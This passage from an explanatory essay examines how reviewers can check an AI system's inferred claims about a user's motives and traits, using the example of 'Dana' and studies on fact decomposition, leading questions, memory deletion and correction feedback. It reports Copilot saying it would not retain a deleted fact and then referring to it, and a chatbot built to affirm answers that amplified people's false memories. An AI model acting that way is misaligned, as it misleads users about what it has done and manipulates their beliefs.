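For this score, they assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that information in the source does not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies because these consist of verifiable statements "rather than debatable or subjective ones". That was a sensible choice for measuring factual errors, but it means that success with biographies is no evidence that the method works for motives.

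*TriQua* has the checker verify that an opinion was expressed. If a text reports that critics found a film thrilling, the checker verifies that the critics expressed a positive view. The same rule would let a reviewer verify "Dana said she was worried about her manager" if she had said so, but it gives no way to verify that she was worried if she said nothing about it.

### Checking why customers acted

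*FECT* (2025), by researchers at Cresta, applies the method to motives and feelings. Cresta's product AI Analyst answers questions about a business's conversations with its customers. If a business asks why customers chose a certain dental plan, for example, the product writes a one-sentence claim about each conversation. The researchers took 17 such questions and 30 conversations for each, for a total of 510 claims. They call a claim "factual" if the conversation supports it, whether or not it is true.

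At first the annotators worked without guidance and disagreed about what "factual" meant. Their Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.28. The researchers then wrote a three-part guideline, under which annotators *decompose* a claim into small units, *decouple* the concrete words from the interpretive ones, and *detach* the relation between the words from their meanings to check it separately.

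The paper's main example is the claim "The customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage." In the conversation, the customer mentions a dentist the family wants to use and later asks to make the change to the plan.

| Step | Part of the claim | Evidence the guideline requires | Evidence in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concrete words | Customer, plan, dentist coverage | An explicit mention or reference | The two sides discuss a dental plan and a dentist |
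| 2. Descriptive words | Specific | Explicit or implied | "there's a specific dentist we want to use" |
| 3. Interpretive words | Chose | Implied is enough | "Let's go ahead and make the change now" |
| 4. Relation | Chose the plan *for* that coverage | Explicit or implied | The customer mentions the dentist, then changes the plan |

A claim counts as factual only if every part of it passes, and this one does. The first three steps are sound. The customer's request to make the change is good evidence of choosing, even though the customer never uses that word.

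The fourth step is weaker, because its evidence is mostly that one remark came before another. A customer who answers a question about dentists that way has probably given at least part of the reason for the change. But the same exchange could occur if the customer had already chosen the plan for its price and only wanted to make sure the dentist was covered. The guideline requires annotators to look at the causal link separately, which is useful, but it doesn't require them to look for other causes.

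Cresta's researchers wrote instructions for language models acting as judges, which say that a judge may verify a relation by inferring the reason behind an action. In their example, a customer discusses a slow delivery without expressing any negative feeling, then asks how to file a complaint. According to the instructions, "the customer must have been annoyed by the slow delivery". Annoyance is the most likely explanation, but the judge has repeated the inference without testing it. A calm customer might also complain to get a refund.

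The best of the 17 judges, OpenAI's o1, caught 83% of the non-factual claims, and 88% of the claims it flagged were non-factual by the human labels. Those labels came from the same guideline, so the result shows only that a model can apply the rules, as with the judge in MirageBench. It doesn't show that following them identifies the right motive.

### What the agreement figure leaves out

With the guideline, kappa between two annotators rose from 0.28 to 0.58. The annotators then met several times to discuss their labels, and the researchers removed the claims they judged inherently ambiguous. For the remaining claims, kappa was 0.82.

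Annotators disagreed mostly about feelings and causes. One customer wrote that they were concerned because their insurance card had not arrived. Some annotators thought this showed only concern, while others thought it supported the claim that the customer was frustrated. Another customer was happy with a new plan's coverage and was also moving house. Annotators disagreed about whether the customer chose the plan because of the coverage or the move.

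The published counts show how much the researchers removed.

| | Claims |
|---|---|
| Kept, factual | 345 |
| Kept, non-factual | 65 |
| Removed, about a feeling | 31 |
| Removed, about a relation such as a cause | 53 |
| Total | 494 |

The researchers removed 84 of the 494 claims (31 + 53), or 17%, and openly report doing so. That is reasonable for a benchmark, because a claim without an agreed label can't be used to test whether a judge is right. But the 0.82 agreement figure covers only the 410 claims left after people removed the ones likely to divide them, and someone reviewing a real file has to judge claims like those too.

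A rough calculation shows how much removing the 84 claims could raise kappa. If each annotator rated 84% of the 410 kept claims factual, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on about 95% of them, or 390 claims. If they agreed on half of the 84 removed claims, and each rated half of those factual, they would agree on about 432 of all 494 claims, or 87.5%, and kappa would be 0.63. If they disagreed on all 84, kappa would be 0.38. These figures are illustrations, because the paper does not report kappa for the full set after the discussions. The kappa of 0.58 from before the exclusion is a better guide to agreement when all claims are reviewed, though the discussions may have improved agreement.

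The result is also limited because the researchers built AI Analyst, which gives them a commercial interest in showing that people can check its claims. The conversations they published are synthetic, written to reproduce patterns in real ones that Cresta keeps private. The customers in them are invented, like MirageBench's personas, so nobody can ask them whether a claim is true.

### The parts of Dana's fear

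A reviewer can check little of the claim "Dana fears her manager's judgement" against her message. If the claim is written as an explanation of what she did, such as "Dana rewrote the approved report because she fears her manager's judgement", the reviewer can also check whether she rewrote the report and whether it had been approved.

| Part | Question | Answer in the message |
|---|---|---|
| Dana has a manager | Does she mention one? | Yes |
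| The manager judged the report | Had the manager approved it? | Yes |
| Dana rewrote the report | Did she? | Yes |
| She did so after the approval | Which came first? | The approval |
| She fears the manager's judgement | Does she say so? | Unknown |
| The fear made her rewrite it | Does she give a reason? | No reason given |

A strict reviewer would correctly reject the claim as unsupported, but two common shortcuts would make it look much better. The first is to score the claim by its share of supported parts, which gives 4/6 = 67% even though the two unsupported parts are the whole interpretation. The second is to accept implied evidence for feelings. A reviewer who does this could decide that rewriting an approved report is itself a sign of worry, and would then be using the behaviour as evidence for the fear that is supposed to explain it.

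Leaving the claim whole is no better. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model tended to accept multipart statements on partial evidence when it treated them as a single unit. A hurried reviewer might do the same with Dana's claim, since most of it is true.

### Why verified parts do not verify the interpretation

The problem remains even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

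1. A fact-checking question can settle a part of a claim only if the source text or the person's knowledge fixes the answer.
2. For Dana's rewriting, the message fixes the answers about the report, the approval, the rewriting and their order.
3. Several explanations fit those answers equally well. Dana may have feared her manager, found a wrong figure or received new data.
4. Answers that fit rival explanations equally well give no reason to prefer one of them.
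5. A reviewer can therefore verify every factual part of the interpretation and still not know whether it is true.

Premise 4 follows from the rule for updating odds on new evidence. For fear against a wrong figure, the rule is:

odds after the answers = odds before × P(answers if fear) / P(answers if wrong figure)

P means probability. If both explanations make the answers certain, the fraction is 1/1 and the odds stay the same, even after ten more questions about the approval.

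Experimental evidence suggests that checking each part of a story separately can miss a false account of causes. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) split summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a model retell the events in the wrong order. In one original summary, Mike is violent before Amy breaks up with him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing before the violence, so the outing seems to have provoked it. Every event in the altered version happened, but the new order shifts the blame to Amy.

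Zheng and colleagues tested automatic checkers on 1,303 sets of such summaries. They scored each checker on how well it ranked the accurate summaries above the altered ones, where guessing gets about 50 and a perfect checker gets 100. FActScore, which checks each fact separately, got 50.45. The same model got 64.23 when it read both texts whole. A new checker that also compared the order of events did only slightly better, at 65.25.

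That failure is fixable in principle, because a reviewer can answer "Which came first?" from the source. Dana's case is harder because the order of events in her file is already correct, and the reason for the rewriting is still unknown.

Confirming that Dana was afraid would not show why she polished the report either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains the philosopher's point that a person can have many reasons for an action and act on only one. People may also act on several reasons at once, but Dana's fear, though it could have been a reason to polish the report, was not the reason she did.

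### Would enough questions settle it?

A defender of the method can reply that the reviewer stopped too early. Premise 3 depends on which questions someone has asked, and better questions would distinguish between the rival explanations. For example, the reviewer could ask whether Dana changed any figures last night, whether she also rewrites documents that her manager never sees, and whether anyone had sent her new data.

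This reply is partly right. Suppose that fear and a wrong figure start out equally likely, and that Dana would have changed a figure with probability 0.9 if she had found an error and 0.3 if she was only anxious. If the document's history shows a changed figure, then without anyone asking Dana how she felt, the odds of fear against error fall from 1:1 to 1:3, which lowers the probability of fear from 50% to 25%.

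But the calculation assumes that fear and a wrong figure are the only possible reasons for rewriting the report. The learner that searched a row of 100 pixels for the edge of a hand needed only seven answers because it started with a complete list of places where the edge could be, but nobody has a complete list of reasons for rewriting a report. New data from a client would also lead to changed figures, and a reviewer who hadn't thought of that would attribute them entirely to the error.

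A poll taken after the 2008 US presidential election, described in Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, shows how easily a list can miss people's reasons. Interviewers asked voters which one issue had mattered most in deciding their vote. Some voters chose from five options or volunteered another, while others answered in their own words. Only 8% of those who heard the list volunteered another issue, but 43% of those who answered in their own words gave one that wasn't on it. The economy was chosen by 58% of the first group and 35% of the second. People answering an open question may give whatever comes to mind first, which isn't necessarily their true reason. But with only the list, the pollsters would have had little sign of how many reasons they had missed.

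The calculation also treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive. Dana could have found the wrong figure because she was anxiously checking the report for the third time, so the changed figure would be evidence of a mistake without being evidence against the fear. To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask Dana why she was checking. Her answer would be valuable, but it would be her own account of her motive, which a document history can't confirm as it can a changed figure.

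A reviewer can therefore rule out particular explanations by asking more questions, and sometimes that is enough. If the file history showed that a colleague had rewritten the report, the reviewer could rule out that Dana rewrote it out of fear. But eliminating the other explanations doesn't show that the remaining one is right, unless the reviewer has good reason to think the list was complete.

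### Asking without supplying the answer

QAGS generates its questions from the claims it is checking. This does little harm when the answers come from a document, which stays the same whatever the question, but the wording of a question can change a person's answer. If a system turns "Dana fears her manager's judgement" into a question for Dana, it will probably produce something like "Were you worried what your manager would think?" This is a leading question because it suggests the motive it is supposed to test.

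Given the facts about Dana, the wording changes what a reviewer learns.

| Question to Dana | What it suggests | Her likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| What led you to rewrite the report? | Only that something did | I found a wrong figure |
| What did you change last night? | Only that she changed something | One of the figures |
| Was it an error, or were you worried? | That the reason is one of the two | An error, though I do worry |
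| Were you worried what your manager would think? | That worry was the reason | Yes |

Dana's last answer is honest, but a reviewer who takes her "yes" as confirmation would record a false explanation of the rewriting. Dana might never notice, because nobody asked her about that explanation.

Leading questions can also change what people remember. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Afterwards, the researchers counted how many of the five false details each person remembered.

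| Who asked the misleading questions | Average false memories, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54 |
| An online survey | 1.08 |
| A chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 |
| A chatbot that affirmed the answers | 1.82 |

The researchers had instructed the last chatbot to agree with people and reinforce their answers. The result therefore shows what can happen if an assistant asks Dana whether she was worried and then praises her honesty, but not how an ordinary assistant behaves. The study also concerned events on a video, which the researchers could check. If wording can add a car to people's memory of a robbery they have just watched, it can probably add a motive to their memory of an evening last week, but this experiment did not test that.

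Interviewers in child abuse investigations face a similar problem with much more at stake. Guidelines tell them to use open prompts such as "Tell me more about what happened yesterday!" But *Associations between emotions and psychophysiological states and confirmation bias in question formulation* cites repeated findings that interviewers still ask closed and leading questions, partly because they try to confirm what they already believe. A system is in much the same position if it writes its questions from notes that include "fears her manager".

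The order of questions also matters. Pew Research Center warns that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to bring up the same considerations in a later open question. A reviewer should therefore ask Dana what led her to rewrite the report before mentioning her manager. Questions about specific events can follow, such as what she changed and when she noticed the error. If the reviewer still needs to ask whether she was worried, Dana's "yes" will come after she has already said that she rewrote the report because a figure was wrong.

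## Corrections from reviewers and what they change

After Dana explains that she rewrote the report because a figure was wrong, someone has to correct the claim in her file that she is a perfectionist. Correction feedback is a change a reviewer makes to a claim for the system to use, such as rejecting, rewording or adding to it. The perfectionist claim is a useful example to trace through a system because it is false, her message never supported it, and a model could easily base other notes on it.

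### Five corrections to one claim

A reviewer can reject a claim, weaken it, replace it, add missing context or restrict its use. Each correction changes Dana's file in a different way.

| Correction | Dana's file afterwards | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | No entry, or "Dana is not a perfectionist" | Why she rewrote the report |
| Weaken | "Dana may be a perfectionist" | Whether she is one |
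| Replace | "Dana rewrote the report because a figure was wrong" | How she treats other work |
| Add context | "Dana is a perfectionist. She rewrote the report after finding a wrong figure" | Whether the context overturns the claim |
| Restrict | "Dana is a perfectionist. Do not use this in advice about her job" | Whether she is one |

Replacing the claim works best here because it removes a false trait and records a reason only Dana knew. Weakening the claim leaves something false in the file, and a model can easily drop the word "may" when it later summarises the entry.

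An outside reviewer who has only the message can reject the claim because nothing supports it, while Dana can reject it because it is untrue. A system should record the reason, because new evidence could justify restoring a claim that only lacked support, but another late-night message should not be enough to restore one that Dana denied.

Restriction suits claims that are true but unwelcome in some settings. Dana does fear her manager's judgement, but she may not want an assistant to bring that up while she drafts an email to him. One participant in a trial by Shaikh and colleagues said they would hide statements about ability, "Even if they were true!" If the only control is a delete button, people will use it for true claims too, and a designer who counts every deletion as an error will underestimate the model's accuracy.

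### What survives a deletion

If Dana deletes "perfectionist", the model may already have used that entry to write others. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a system retrieves old memories, shows them to a language model with the new messages, and stores what the model writes. In the paper's example, Alice tells an assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate note of the code, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting Alice's message leaves the code in the summary, the note and the profile entry.

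In Dana's file, the model might have inferred from "perfectionist" that she "wants several rounds of revision" and "needs reassurance that a draft is good enough". Both notes remain when she deletes the trait, and they may be harder to correct because the entry that would have shown where they came from is gone.

Commercial assistants have continued to use or reveal facts that users tried to delete. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives an example in which a user removed a sensitive fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, but referred to it later in the conversation because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, a user could delete the prompts that mentioned Paris, but the model's replies still revealed where the user lived. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory,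 describes the same gap in research systems that let people delete a memory by hand, where deleting the entry on the screen does not remove the summaries written from it.

To fix this, a system has to record what each note came from. Ohrimenko proposes a provenance graph, which links every reply to the messages in the model's context when it wrote that reply. Deleting a message then also deletes the replies written with it in context, the replies written with those in context, and so on. Ameur and colleagues apply a similar rule with encryption. The key that unlocks each note depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying one key makes every later note in the chain unreadable, including copies in backups.

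The rule is thorough because it ignores whether the model actually used the deleted item, and this makes it expensive. If a system forgets a random share *p* of a person's messages, a note written from *f* messages survives with probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

Suppose the system deletes a note whenever it forgets any of the messages the note was written from. If it forgets 1% of messages, a note written from four of them has a 0.99⁴ = 96% chance of surviving, and a note written from 130 has a 0.99¹³⁰ = 27% chance. Ameur and colleagues' measurements were close to these figures. Forgetting 1% of messages erased 3.8% of the notes when the model wrote from four messages at a time, and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. Under this rule, deleting "perfectionist" would remove every note the model wrote with that entry in its input, including a correct one about a client's deadline.

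Ameur and colleagues suggest having the model rewrite the lost notes from whatever survives. This works for Alice, whose door code was deleted along with her message. It may not help Dana, whose message is accurate and who has no reason to delete it. The model would reread the two sentences that first led it to call her a "perfectionist" and could draw the same conclusion.

### Deriving the claim again

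Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, measured how much a model can recover after a deletion. They designed 456 secrets and placed them in long invented conversations. Some messages state each secret outright, while others imply it only in combination, as when a contract names a firm, a filing names the firm's owner, and a record of a dinner names the owner's spouse. The test model could not work out the secret from any one of these indirect messages alone.

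Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated a secret, along with everything derived from them. They then gave a model the relevant material that remained and a multiple-choice question that it could decline to answer. Across five memory designs and four models, the model still recovered 85% to 99% of the secrets. When a model chose ten more messages to delete, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough to protect the average secret, but the search for candidates often missed the right ones.

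They also asked each assistant the question in the normal way, so that it had to find the relevant memories itself. One assistant, which ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and retrieved whole sessions, answered correctly for 24% of the secrets after the first deletion, although the surviving material was enough to answer for 99%. Dana might test her own deletion by asking, "Am I a perfectionist?" If the assistant says it doesn't know, that is weak evidence that the idea is gone, because a request for feedback on her next report could retrieve the messages that suggested it.

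These percentages do not apply to traits. Zhang and colleagues planted enough evidence to establish each secret, whereas nothing in Dana's message establishes that she is a perfectionist. In one respect, a model may infer a trait again more easily than a secret, since a model that over-infers needs only a suggestive message. Deleting messages is also the wrong remedy for Dana, because it would remove true records to prevent a false inference from them.

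A better remedy is to store the correction beside the message, noting that Dana rewrote the report because a figure was wrong and that she rejects the description "perfectionist". The model would then read the explanation whenever it read the message, but it might still ignore the explanation, as the models in the pilot by Sun and colleagues did when a user's later messages undercut an entry.

### A system that revises its own claims

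Shaikh and colleagues built general user models to learn about a person from their computer use. These models work in four steps and show where a correction could enter such a system.

1. **Observe.** The system records what the person does. A vision model transcribes screenshots and describes the person's actions.
2. **Propose.** A language model writes its reasoning, then a proposition about the person, and then a confidence score from 1 to 10. The prompt asks how much evidence supports the proposition, so the score is an estimate of support.
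3. **Retrieve.** The system searches for earlier propositions on the same subject, giving preference to recent ones. A model classes each as practically identical, similar or unrelated.
4. **Revise.** Where an old proposition and a new one overlap, the model rereads both with the observations behind them, rewrites the proposition and scores it again.

The paper's example concerns its first author, who likes to look at ice cream recipes.

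| | Proposition | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing | 6 |
| New | User messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting | 6 |
| Revised | User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes | 10 |

Revision has turned two propositions about behaviour into a claim about attention, with the highest possible score. The claim may well be true of this author, but sending a colleague a recipe in a meeting doesn't show that the sender was distracted, and the second incident is weak support for "regularly". Dana rewrote her report on two evenings, and the same step could turn those two accurate observations into "regularly reworks finished documents" at confidence 10. Revision can also lower a score, particularly when propositions contradict each other.

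### How people rated the propositions

Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people build a model from their last 200 emails. Each person judged the accuracy of 30 propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They rated 76% of the full system's propositions accurate, compared with 73% without retrieval and 74% without retrieval or revision. These differences were not significant, so retrieval and revision did not clearly make the propositions more accurate.

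Retrieval did improve the confidence scores. To measure how well confidence tracked the ratings, Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here *p* is the system's confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the person rated the proposition accurate and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. When the system gave a proposition its top confidence score, people always rated the proposition accurate.

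A score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the score from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.76, which is 0.76 × 0.24² + 0.24 × 0.76² = 0.18. The comparison is a little unfair because the 76% acceptance rate was not available to the system in advance, but it shows how little the individual confidence scores added.

In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled propositions accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Shaikh and colleagues still describe the system as calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence. They reasonably prefer this to overconfidence, since an assistant that gives a true claim low confidence does less harm than one that acts on a false claim. But underconfidence makes the scores less useful for directing review. If Dana checked only the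 low-confidence entries, she could spend much of her time on claims she agreed with.

The participants judged the propositions using different kinds of knowledge. A survey question asked how accurately the propositions reflected what was in their email, which is closer to asking whether the emails supported them than whether they were true. One person remarked that the emails in that account were not representative of their life. Another found a false proposition that the system had drawn from a phishing message with fairly high confidence. That participant knew the email had nothing to do with their interests, but the system lacked that information. The five people in the longer trial were acquaintances of the researchers, or acquaintances of acquaintances, and may have judged more leniently as a result.

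### What an edit would change

Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on this system, has a memory page where users can read, edit, delete and add propositions. The researchers asked participants in interviews whether they had edited any propositions, but they report no test of what an edit changes, so its effects have to be inferred from the design.

Each proposition is stored with the observations and reasoning behind it, which should help a reviewer see that "perfectionist" rests on one message about a report. If Dana deletes the proposition, though, the observations remain, and the next late evening gives the system another reason to propose it again. The retrieval step would then find no old entry to compare it with.

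The system treats its own retractions differently. When revision lowers a proposition's confidence to zero, the system keeps the proposition in storage for transparency but excludes it from ordinary query results. Handling Dana's rejections the same way would preserve a record of them. To keep a rejected claim from returning, the revision step would also have to look up the entry and identify the zero as Dana's decision. Otherwise, it might raise the score when the next similar message arrived.

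Gumbo also lets users respond to its suggestions with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a comment. It turns a thumbs down into a sentence such as "User disliked the following suggestion" and feeds that back as one more observation. This is sensible for suggestions, which people may dislike only because the timing is bad. But it would be a poor way to handle Dana's report of the wrong figure, because she was there and her account should outweigh anything the model infers from a screenshot of her editing at eleven at night.

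### Editable profiles in recommender systems

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system in which edits take effect. Most recommender systems represent a person's taste as a long list of numbers that nobody can read or usefully edit, so a user who wants different recommendations has to behave differently for a while. This system replaced the numbers with text. One language model summarised a person's past reviews of films or hotels in a short profile, and a second predicted the person's rating of an item from that profile and the item's title.

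To test editing, Ramos and colleagues took 200 users whose profiles contained no preference about a feature, such as comedy in films. They had a language model add a statement to each profile that the user liked the feature. The recommender ranked 100 items with the feature and 100 without it, both before and after the edit. The share of top-ten items with the feature rose for every feature they tried, without any retraining.

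The edit worked because the recommender read nothing about the user except the profile. An assistant that also reads Dana's past messages gives her less control, even if its memory page looks just as easy to edit, because those messages may still reflect her old preference. A system that later rebuilt the profile from the same reviews would lose the edit unless it had saved the change separately.

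Ramos and colleagues simulated these users, so nobody knows whether real people would have made useful edits. They also found it difficult to add dislikes. Reviews averaged four stars out of five, so few of the profiles used to train the recommender included negative preferences. Dana might have a similar problem if she wrote only "not a perfectionist". Writing "leaves loose ends, but fixes wrong figures" would give a model more information. The recommender was GPT-2, a 2019 model, so newer ones may handle dislikes much better.

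### Whether reviewers can tell that a correction worked

In three recent experiments, people corrected systems without being told that the systems did not use their corrections. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) provide the background in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that a face detector had supposedly drawn. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and included errors in 18 of the photographs. Some participants only marked each result right or wrong. Others also deleted and redrew boxes, and the researchers told them that the detector would learn from this between rounds.

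The people who redrew boxes gave lower estimates of the detector's accuracy and trusted it less, whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over the three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember an error better after spending time fixing it.

The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed about the detector. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tried to separate these differences in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. Experiment 1 had 107 participants and used the same photographs, with accuracy fixed at 80%. It varied whether participants redrew boxes or only marked results right or wrong, and whether they believed the detector was updating. That belief had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The table compares participants who redrew boxes with those who did not.

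| Measure | 2020 study | Experiment 1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference (p = 0.050) |
| Trust | Lower (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative (p < 0.05) |

Each *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if redrawing boxes had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

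Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2026 paper that, where a task has an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 study, but neither effect was significant in Experiment 1. That experiment also could not test whether improvement made a difference, because the detector's accuracy never changed.

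Correcting obvious errors may still make people think less of a system. The result for estimated accuracy is right at the threshold, and Experiment 1 had fewer participants than the earlier study. But Experiment 1 adds little evidence for the effect, and it is not an independent replication, because two of its four groups consist of data from 2020.

Experiments 2 and 3 used text. A classifier labelled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants gave the system no feedback, some corrected the label and rated the words, and some also chose better words. The researchers told the last two groups that the system was learning from their feedback, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. In fact, the system never changed, and its accuracy was 80% in every round.

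The amount of feedback made no significant difference to trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment, but people in all groups thought the classifier was improving. Among 144 crowdworkers in Experiment 2, estimated accuracy rose with each round. Experiment 3 varied the order of the passages, in case the later ones happened to make the classifier look better, and estimates by 94 students still rose between the first round and the last. The students also rated the listed words as more relevant by the end.

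Honeycutt and colleagues think the results for faces and text differed because feedback on text was more subjective. A face is either in the box or not, while people can disagree about which five words matter most, and participants may have gradually accepted the classifier's choices. That is plausible, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity within one task. Reading a passage also differs from looking at a photograph in other ways, and only the text classifier explained its decisions. Feedback cannot explain the rise, because people who gave none saw the same improvement.

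None of these experiments involved claims about people. If the result applies to such claims, judging traits should resemble the text task more than the face task, because two reasonable people can disagree about whether "perfectionist" fits. Dana could correct her file for a month and feel that the assistant understood her better when it didn't. She might also have grown used to its descriptions. In Experiment 1, participants who believed the detector was updating gave an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it used their feedback correctly, although it had used none. A developer who wants to know whether corrections work should therefore compare what the system writes before and after them rather than rely on users' impressions.

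### Asking the model to reconsider

A reviewer who doubts a claim may ask the model to think again. MentalLoom, the October 2026 benchmark of ambiguous encounters by Fong and colleagues, shows what can happen when a person asks again without adding evidence. A judge model sorted each explanation by how firmly the reply stated it, and its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample (Cohen's kappa 0.82). These are the averages across the eight models for narrators who had disclosed no distress.

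| Request | Possible | Likely | High certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| List plausible explanations | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| "I keep replaying this": what explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| Still unsettled: what explains it? | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Needs a clear answer: what explains it? | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

On average, the models became more likely to favour one explanation, but they expressed certainty about as rarely at the end as at the start. The largest increase came at the second request, though much of it probably reflects the wording, since the first request asked for a list and the second asked for the model's opinion. Comparing the final request with the same request sent on its own gives better evidence, because the wording is identical.

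The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The share of high-certainty explanations rose from 2.5% to 18.3% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% for Nemotron-3-Super, but fell from 9.1% to 1.7% for Qwen3-8B. The explanations also became more favourable to the narrator. Fong and colleagues scored each one +1, 0 or −1 for how favourable it was, then multiplied the score by 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on how firmly the model stated it. Expressed as a percentage, the average rose from 3.8 to 17.7 over the four turns, and from 5.2 to 23.4 when the narrator had disclosed social anxiety. Fong and colleagues suggest that models may treat a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction and respond with reassurance.

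If the model answers more firmly when asked the same question again, that isn't evidence that Dana is a perfectionist, because the model still has only her two sentences. If it backs down and apologises for overreaching, that doesn't show that she isn't a perfectionist either.

Asking the model again can still help a reviewer judge whether Dana's message supports the inference, because the reviewer can check the answer against the message. The reviewer can ask which words suggest perfectionism and what else would explain them. If the model can cite only "again" and "last night", the claim has little support, however confident the answer sounds.

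MentalLoom did not test what happens when someone disputes a claim about themselves. Its narrators asked about another person's behaviour and never told the model it was wrong. If Dana replies that she found a wrong figure, she gives the model a fact it did not have, which is a good reason for its answer to change.

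## Whether a person's agreement confirms a claim about them

Suppose an assistant shows Dana the fourth claim in her file, "You fear your manager's judgement," and she says yes. Although she is the one who would know, how much her answer supports the claim depends on how likely she would have been to say yes if it were false. If she accepts almost any sensible description of herself, her agreement with this one gives little information.

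### The case for taking her word

Dana remembers the harsh appraisal, knows how she feels before a meeting with her manager, and can recall the weeks when she never thought about him.

The philosopher Donald Davidson defended this kind of knowledge in "First Person Authority" (1984). Listeners presume that people are right when they sincerely say what they themselves believe, want or intend, but not when they describe other people's minds. Davidson's explanation was that a listener who hears Dana say "I dread his verdict" has to work out what she means by those words, while Dana does not. He argued that if speakers did not generally know what they meant, listeners would have nothing to interpret.

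Davidson accepted that speakers can be wrong about their own attitudes and that other evidence can overrule them. His argument concerns attitudes such as beliefs, wishes and intentions, and it extends fairly naturally to the fear of something in particular. It fits some other entries in Dana's file less well. "Dana is a perfectionist" compares her with other people, and "the fear made her rewrite the report" gives the cause of an action. Dana can know exactly what she means by both sentences and still be wrong about whether they are true.

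On this argument, what Dana says unprompted also counts for more than her yes, because the model chose the words she is agreeing to. "Judgement" could mean her manager's view of the report, her next appraisal or his opinion of her as a person. If she is thinking of the appraisal when she says yes, she has confirmed a narrower claim than the one in her file.

### Mistaken reports of reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) provides the best-known evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one of its studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly all of them denied that position had mattered.

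Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by judging which causes would be plausible, using beliefs they share with everyone around them, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who chose a stocking because it was on the right might therefore say they preferred its finer knit, because that seems a more plausible reason.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea with a description of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged the applicant and reported how much each fact had influenced them. Other people saw only a summary of the facts and guessed how each one would influence such a judgement. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

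| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and the real influences | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she is | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that a superb academic record is supposed to count. On the other three judgements, their reports did not correlate with what had influenced them, but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. The correlations are rough because each compares averages for only five facts, and averages can't show whether individual participants knew what had influenced them.

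If the same thing happens with Dana, her agreement about a cause adds very little evidence for it. A language model has learned from human writing that people who redo approved work are often worried about the boss, and Dana has picked up the same idea. When she agrees that fear made her rewrite the report, she may be applying that idea to herself, just as the model applied it to her.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe when people get their reasons right. The real cause has to be noticeable and plausible, and few other plausible causes should come to mind. The wrong figure in Dana's report meets the first two conditions. An assistant that asks her about fear undermines the third by suggesting a plausible cause that had no effect.

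Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they say their studies do not show that people could never be accurate. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson also grant that people have a great deal of private knowledge, including what they were attending to and what they intended, and that people know their own emotions better than any observer does. So they would give Dana's account of her fear more weight than her account of what the fear caused.

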